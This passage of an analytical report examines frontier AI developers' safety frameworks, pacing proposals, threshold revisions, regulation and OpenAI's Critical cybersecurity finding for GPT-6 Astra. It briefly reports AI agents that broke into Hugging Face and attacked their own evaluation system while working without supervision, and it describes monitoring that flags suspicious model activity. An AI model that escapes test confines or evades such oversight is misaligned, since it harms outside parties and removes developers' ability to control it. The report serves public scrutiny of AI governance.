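OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, public by May 2026, comes closer. OpenAI wrote this second document to show how it meets its legal duties. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use, if the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Agents that attack their own evaluation system seem to fit. But it addresses severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, but still far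 above the harm from a break-in at one company.

The same document lists sandboxing, with outgoing connections restricted by default, among OpenAI's protections against insider threats. So a written safeguard probably did apply to the Hugging Face test, though OpenAI seems to have intended it for dishonest employees rather than the model.

The answer is less clear for the other three developers. Google DeepMind's framework requires an approved safety case before release, but most of the testing is over by then. Anthropic's risk reports cover what its models might do inside the company, but they estimate the risk and don't set conditions for running a test. Meta had an outside firm run its test, and a developer's promises don't automatically bind its contractors.

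These gaps arise because developers must decide how well to protect a test before it shows whether the model has crossed a threshold. The only safe course is to assume the worst plausible result until the test is over. Developers would then run every hacking test of a new frontier model under the protections meant for the next level up, which is expensive but much cheaper than halting development.

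The law doesn't clearly require OpenAI to cover every internal use. OpenAI says it designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. If OpenAI has read them correctly, neither requires such coverage, but regulators might read them more strictly. OpenAI also describes procedures for reporting critical safety incidents under the Californian law, which would help only after a break-in.

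New York's RAISE Act is harder to classify, since OpenAI doesn't name it in the document. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* groups it with SB 53 as a transparency bill. Such a law can require a company to publish its plans without specifying when a model may start running. The company may also follow a different plan from the one it publishes. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real".

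During 2026, Amodei's proposals moved checks to earlier stages of development. In June he wanted AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, according to The Decoder. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that by November he wanted companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Regulators could then block training or internal use as well as a release. This fits the incidents better, because a model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, unlike an aircraft in a hangar.

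### Slowing down to restore a "before"

Checks at each stage still need time between the stages. If a company starts on its next model the day it finishes the last one, and uses the finished model to do much of the work, nobody has long to study what the company has just built. This is the worry about recursive self-improvement, and it is why many people in the industry now talk about *pacing*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given place build AI above a specified level of capability. Shortly before the paper appeared, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

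Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Besides recursive self-improvement, he was worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

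1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes China.

He did not want companies to stop training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised to accept evaluators as well.

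*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation. Its most specific proposal is a speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use that model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Companies could still legally use AI as an ordinary assistant in development. The limit targets *full* recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon.

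Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei calls experiments rather than permanent commitments. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted this, and that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix over 18,000 internal security issues. Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable.

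Of these measures, only postponing pretraining could help with harm during training, because it gives people time before the first stage begins. The 14-day wait starts after training ends and restricts one kind of internal use. Employees can still use the model for safety work and test it during those two weeks, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened during a test.

### What a waiting period buys

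A waiting period matters most when progress is fastest. Suppose six more generations of models separate today's AI from something very dangerous. The first takes 120 days to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because the AI building it has improved. Each new model must wait before it can help build the next.

| Wait per model | Time for all six | Time for the last three |
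|---|---|---|
| None | 236 days | 26 days |
| 14 days | 320 days | 68 days |
| 60 days | 596 days | 206 days |
| 90 days | 776 days | 296 days |

Without a wait, the last three models arrive within a month, too quickly for any institution to respond to each one separately. A wait sets a minimum interval between models, however fast the research gets. The figures are invented and overstate the delay, because the older model can continue the research during the wait.

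How long the interval needs to be depends on what people have to do in it. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model's time horizon, so 14 days might allow one careful measurement and leave no time to fix anything. Even 90 days looks short compared with the eleven months Anthropic took to close the gap in its bioweapon filters.

### Limits tied to a measure of progress

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Besides the safeguard checks described earlier, they want evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. This is quite a change from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence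 would take something like a global surveillance regime.

They propose to define the levels mainly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>

A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10. One that always gives it a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, which is better.

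A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has any tools to misuse, which is an advantage that Altman and Brockman don't mention. A perplexity threshold could therefore apply at the first of the four moments, where most capability evaluations come too late. But InfoCom reports that Pachocki, who had called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from having a model reason step by step. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in what they can do as agents. Altman calls the limits a "high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

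### Rivals, lost benefits and waits that are too short

A company that waits may fall behind. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would solve this problem inside the United States but not abroad. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If American companies alone waited 90 days after each model, and lost the full 90 days each time, they would lose a six-month lead after two models and a one-year lead after four.

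Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and would have less to steal. That is plausible while they are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up. Amodei would also restrict chip exports and China's remote access to data centres.

Others start from the same arithmetic and want much more than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is nowhere near that long, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace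 the frontier*, had compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near a precipice. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Thezvi finds no argument for that last belief. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every country joined it. This would be useful to know because an international agreement could address the worry about rival states but not the lost benefits.

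Those benefits could be large. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about seven million people die every six weeks. If the delay pushed every later medical advance back by six weeks, and those advances would have saved 1 per cent of these people, about 70,000 more people would die. The actual toll is probably far lower, because researchers can go on using the models they already have, and Anthropic might have lost more time to a serious accident. But since even a short wait could do harm, a waiting period ought to be long enough to change a decision.

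Enforcement is the least developed part of all these plans. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows how pacing would work and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Altman and Brockman leave open how their limits would be enforced and what governments would do. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry, that Amodei would give too much power to a regulator that nobody has made trustworthy.

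Anthropic's voluntary steps are just as hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule also depends on Anthropic's own judgment of what counts as safety work. An improvement to the software that monitors agents may count, for example, even if it also lets the company run more agents on building the next model.

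## Whether developers keep their standards when they become costly

Anthropic could drop its 14-day wait tomorrow, because no law requires it. Most preparedness standards are also voluntary, so the company that wrote a standard can rewrite it, and it will be most tempted to do so when keeping the standard becomes a burden.

### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is *time inconsistent* if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to live on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never build flood defences there, but once people have built houses, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences. People who foresee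 this build houses there despite the announcement.

Nobody in this story has to be dishonest. The government may mean what it says on the day it says it.

A company that promises to pause AI development at a set threshold gives up almost nothing while its models are weak. It benefits at once, because regulators trust it more and cautious researchers want to work there. By the time a model nears the threshold, the company has already had most of these benefits but has yet to bear the losses from pausing.

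Rivals make this worse. Suppose two companies are both close to a dangerous threshold, and each has to decide whether to pause. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| **A continues** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each company would pause only if the other did. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too (10 instead of 7). If B continues, A does better by continuing (4 instead of 0). A therefore has to guess. If *q* is the chance that B pauses, A should pause when:

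10*q* > 7*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

Pausing is the better choice for a company when *q*, the chance it gives to the other company pausing, is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If each company puts that chance at 50 per cent, both continue and get 4, although both would have preferred to pause together and get 10.

An unconditional promise by A to pause would solve the problem if B believed it, but B knows that A would regret keeping it if B continued. A conditional promise ("I will pause if you do") removes the regret, but it works only if each company can see what the other is doing.

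Conditional promises also fail if winning the race is valuable enough. If a company got 12 points instead of 7 for continuing while its rival paused, it would continue whatever the rival did. Someone outside the two companies would then have to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 4 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice in both versions of the game, whatever the rival did.

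### Telling learning from erosion

It would be a mistake to treat every weakened standard as a broken promise. As thezvi points out, a company that could never make its rules more lenient would have to avoid strict rules from the start. Four questions help to distinguish a company that has learned something from one that is giving way:

1. Did it make the change before any of its models was near the threshold?
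2. Did it state a reason?
3. Did anyone outside the company review the change?
4. Does the change leave the risk no higher?

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required them every three months. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams test often rather than well. That is plausible, and by Anthropic's account its models had not yet reached the thresholds for harmful capabilities. But Anthropic relaxed the deadline just after missing it, so it shouldn't expect everyone to accept its explanation on trust.

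The other amendment, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model, from the list of attackers that Anthropic's ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, which doesn't require theft. That may well be right too. But Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect that same month, so an outsider can't tell whether the company had learned that the requirement was unnecessary or found that it couldn't meet it in time.

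### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, contains a *marginal-risk clause*. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area, once it has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival did, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
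- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a model, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 99 of them while the rival's would stop 50. If all 100 can easily switch to the rival's model, they will, and OpenAI's strict safeguards will mostly inconvenience honest users.

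But some malicious users may not switch models. If 40 of the 100 try only OpenAI's model, and OpenAI lowers its safeguards so that they stop 80 per cent of attempts, successes among those 40 rise from 0.4 to 8 a year. The case for the clause therefore depends on how easily malicious users change models. OpenAI would have to estimate that itself, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer.

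Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, object that the framework treats competition between developers only as a reason to tolerate more risk. They think this supports the hypothesis that unregulated developers will race to the bottom on safety.

OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival to prevent a race to weaken safeguards. The requirement would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it ties the minimum to whichever developer is least careful. If the rival's safeguards stop 50 per cent of attempts, stopping 51 per cent would be enough. If five developers all had this clause, all five could lower their safeguards to just above the weakest, and only their own judgements about overall risk would hold them back.

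One advantage of the clause is that it requires a company to disclose that it has lowered its safeguards, which a company under pressure might do even without the clause.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made a larger change. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summed up the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did.

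Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One of them is that a company whose AI can automate research should be able to stop even its own chief executive from misusing it.

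Anthropic's main reason, as in the game above, is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave reasons drawn from experience when it announced the new version. It had hoped that clearly reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Governments had also moved slowly.

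Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the requirements at higher levels. It cites a RAND report that calls security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. This seems to be to its credit, since few outsiders would have noticed if it had.

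Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists goals on which it grades itself, and a risk report published every three to six months. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security.

There are also some conditional promises. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, sets them out as follows:

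| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

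Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once a model reaches the company's threshold for automating AI research. They also don't cover what seems the most likely situation, in which a rival is a few months behind and nobody is sure how good its safeguards are. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, but it hasn't promised to.

Anthropic has, however, made it harder to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse. If it wants to go ahead largely because its rivals are just as dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. It must also publish what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it did to warn the public. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause doesn't itself require board approval.

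GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, thinks that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. The first outside check, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen some of the evidence that Anthropic kept private. The risk may still have been low, but reports have to be convincing if they are to replace a pledge.

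GovAI's argument is strongest if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge anyway. In the two-company game, an unconditional promise is valuable as long as the rival thinks there is more than a 57 per cent chance that the company will keep it. If Anthropic's rivals never believed the pledge, dropping it did little harm. There isn't much evidence either way. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, but that doesn't show they would have joined a pause.

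### Redefining the thresholds

A company can also keep its rule but redefine what triggers it. Anthropic did this twice in the months before its August 2026 risk report.

It changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. In February, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately funded team with expert support make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must substitute for scarce human expertise, letting a well-funded team develop and deploy such a weapon without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

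Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. The wording is also stricter in one respect, because the weapon now only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19, but it is narrower in another. Thezvi accepts the shortage of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. For example, a model might help a team that already has a specialist finish in six months instead of five years. That would be a significant help, but it might not count as a substitute for the specialist.

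The threshold for automating AI research has changed more often. In February, a model reached it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not in how productive researchers are. Since July, a model has reached the threshold if either of these is true:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
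- AI progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the rate of progress is a hard condition to meet. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, fitting two years' progress into one means growing 81-fold, not 18-fold.

Suppose AI used to progress by 10 points a year and would have slowed to 5 by now because the easy discoveries are gone, but AI tools keep it at 10. Anthropic decided that this doesn't meet the threshold, even though the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. It argues that such a trend might continue at the same speed, while the company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

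This reasoning makes sense for detecting a runaway process. It is less reassuring for oversight, because in this example AI already does half the work that advances research, and people may understand that half less well.

Version 3.0 also dropped an older, lower threshold at an awkward time. A model would reach that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Some of the duties attached to the threshold remain, since Anthropic's risk reports must still cover misaligned models in sensitive positions.

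By August, an unreleased Anthropic model had scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, thezvi reports. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to the doubling in the new definition. The estimate is uncertain and covers only well-defined tasks, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. But it suggests that the answer may soon depend on the definition's exact wording.

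Thezvi finds the new wording for AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He objects to the habit of revising standards. He now expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but he would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry are good at finding reasons to dismiss one.

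### How the changes fare

| Change | Made before the threshold was near? | Reason stated? | Outside review? | Risk no higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause (April 2025) | Not in biology, where OpenAI treated a model as High three months later | Yes | None required | Required, but OpenAI is the judge |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 (February 2026) | No for AI research | Yes, at length | Trust consulted | Probably higher if Anthropic would have kept its pledge |
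| Anthropic's weapons threshold (May 2026) | Unclear | Yes, briefly | Trust consulted | Probably little changed |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold (July 2026) | No | Yes | Trust consulted | Unclear |

In the table, "trust consulted" refers to Anthropic's rule that its board approves policy changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is separate from management but is part of Anthropic's own governance, so consulting it is only a weak form of outside review.

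Every change came with a reason, but that is the easiest of the four questions to satisfy. The weapons threshold probably matters least in practice, since Anthropic already applies its ASL-3 protections and plans to extend them to more kinds of request when a model crosses it. The AI research threshold matters more because crossing it would bring the promises to delay into force and could make an independent review compulsory.

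Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to reflect both lessons learned and a weakening of standards. Anthropic learned that thresholds are more ambiguous than it had expected and that one company may be unable to implement some safeguards alone. But these lessons could have supported a promise to stop when in doubt. Anthropic instead chose to give itself more freedom at a time when that freedom was becoming valuable.

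### What the text of a framework guarantees

Even if nobody changes a framework, its wording may leave the company free to do as it likes. Coggins and colleagues examined how much freedom OpenAI's framework leaves the company. They used *affordance theory*, which studies what an object makes it easy, hard or impossible for people to do. A car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt *requests* that he fasten it, which he can ignore, while a car that won't start until he does *demands* it. An object can also *encourage*, *discourage*, *refuse* or *allow* an action.

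Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions in this way for OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks the framework covers with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found requests for systematic evaluation in only three categories and no demands in any. They concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any particular safety practice, because the chief executive can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without it.

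Parts of their argument are weaker than the conclusion suggests. They say the framework demands nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however well written. They also interpret OpenAI's removal of the "Medium" capability level from the framework as encouragement to release models at that level, but it seems more accurate to say that reaching Medium has no consequences. And they describe Sam Altman as a leader of the board's safety committee, based on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the original members, but he left the committee later that year.

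The analysis covers the wording of one framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, not what OpenAI does. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for many risks outside the framework, including bias and deception.

Their central finding holds despite these objections because it depends only on the clause that lets the leadership act alone. If one person can waive every requirement, outsiders who rely on the framework are really relying on that person. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, since the final decision usually rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. But they can't approve a risk report alone if it depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. Anthropic also promises to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, though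 that firm doesn't check whether the result was safe.

### What outsiders can enforce

In the two-company game, a large enough penalty made both companies pause. Governments have begun to introduce penalties, but a law can require three different things: publishing a standard, following it, or reaching a level of safety set by someone else.

| Measure | Publish a standard? | Keep it? | Reach a set level of safety? | Largest fine |
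|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, under its code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed the code | Partly: companies must reduce serious risks, but propose the acceptable level themselves | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
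| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | | Auditors can check | No | |
| White House accord, signed September 2026 | | Voluntary | No | None |

Anthropic counts the California and New York laws and the European code as a success for its original policy, because they require developers to write and publish frameworks of the kind it pioneered. California's law also makes it illegal for large developers to break the commitments in their published frameworks.

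The fines in American states are small. California's maximum is $1 million, which a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every ten minutes. If a pause cost that company 1 per cent of a year's revenue, the loss would equal 500 of California's maximum fines. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue, which is enough to affect a decision.

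A company can avoid breaking its standard by changing it. Under California's SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This turns one of the four questions, whether the company states a reason, into a legal duty. The law doesn't address whether the threshold was near, require an outside review, or forbid a change that raises the risk. Time inconsistency therefore remains a problem, because a developer can still legally amend a standard it finds inconvenient.

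Developers can also choose which promises to make legally enforceable. Anthropic's conditional promises to delay are in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, not in the separate framework it wrote to meet its legal duties, so California probably can't enforce them unless Anthropic repeats them in that framework.

Audits would help when a company fails to keep a standard without deciding to. An auditor might have noticed much sooner that Anthropic was running contractors' chats without its bioweapon filters, a gap that The Next Web dates from May 2025 to April 2026. The six companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce that commitment.

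None of the American measures sets a minimum level of safety for models. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. The EU comes closest to this. The European Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market, so the developer would have to convince a regulator that gains nothing from the release.

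## The case of GPT-6 Astra: a threshold set in advance and then reached

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. This was apparently the first time a developer had placed one of its models at the highest level of the developer's own scale.

### What OpenAI had promised

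Under version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI must "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote there that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached this level. The halt may therefore have been a placeholder until the company worked out the safeguards. But OpenAI had not published an update by the time Astra arrived.

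The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a different threshold and different consequences:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First way to reach Critical | Exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Second way | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | The same |
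| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

No model will probably ever exploit every piece of software, so under the 2023 wording OpenAI could have denied that a model was Critical by pointing to one program it couldn't exploit. The 2025 threshold is easier to meet, which makes it a better warning, but the 2025 version is vaguer about what happens once a model reaches it.

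The 2023 version included a worked example of this situation. In the example, OpenAI's staff forecast that a model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training finishes. The company stops training the model until protections lower the risk to High, and outside auditors confirm that they do. OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that such a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

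The 2023 version allowed work that made a model safer to continue during a halt, but the 2025 instruction doesn't include this exception. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a form of development, so a company that followed the 2025 instruction literally would have to stop some of its safety work too.

### The dispute over an earlier model

Some people thought OpenAI should have halted before it said anything about Astra. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the break-in met the definition of Critical. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies,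 thought the models met the definition on a plain reading of the framework, because the agents had worked alone for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions. On 7 August it said it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High. The statement left unclear whether the unreleased model was one of them.

The wording allows either answer. Under the first definition, the flaws have to cover all severity levels and many systems, and the Midas Project's founder conceded that the ones used against Hugging Face might not qualify. The second definition seems a closer fit, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But it applies only if Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and the strategy was "novel", and the thresholds don't define either word.

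A similar argument arose in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the model had not shown. The framework uses that phrase to describe the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation is possible but not the obvious one. By July, agents had operated independently for days, which, as the critics pointed out, made that interpretation hard to rely on.

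Calling the July model Critical might have made little practical difference at the time, because OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in anyway. It would have mattered more as a precedent. Outsiders could then have compared the pause with the halt OpenAI had promised.

### Four weeks in August

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how quickly the question came up again. After a few days of tests on Astra, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical, and it announced this the next day. The main dates are:

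| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
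| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

A lot of work continued, however. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Afterwards, smaller training runs went on, as did Astra training and testing that met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of other Astra jobs were still waiting on 18 August. The runs OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back did little to delay the version customers were about to get.

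It is also hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no part. The threshold more clearly explains the measures OpenAI added on 7 August, which included monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all of its training and testing with tools.

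The new system inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. According to OpenAI, this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, a considerable amount for a company short of chips.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's code that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests run by OpenAI's experts, it also successfully attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating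 system.

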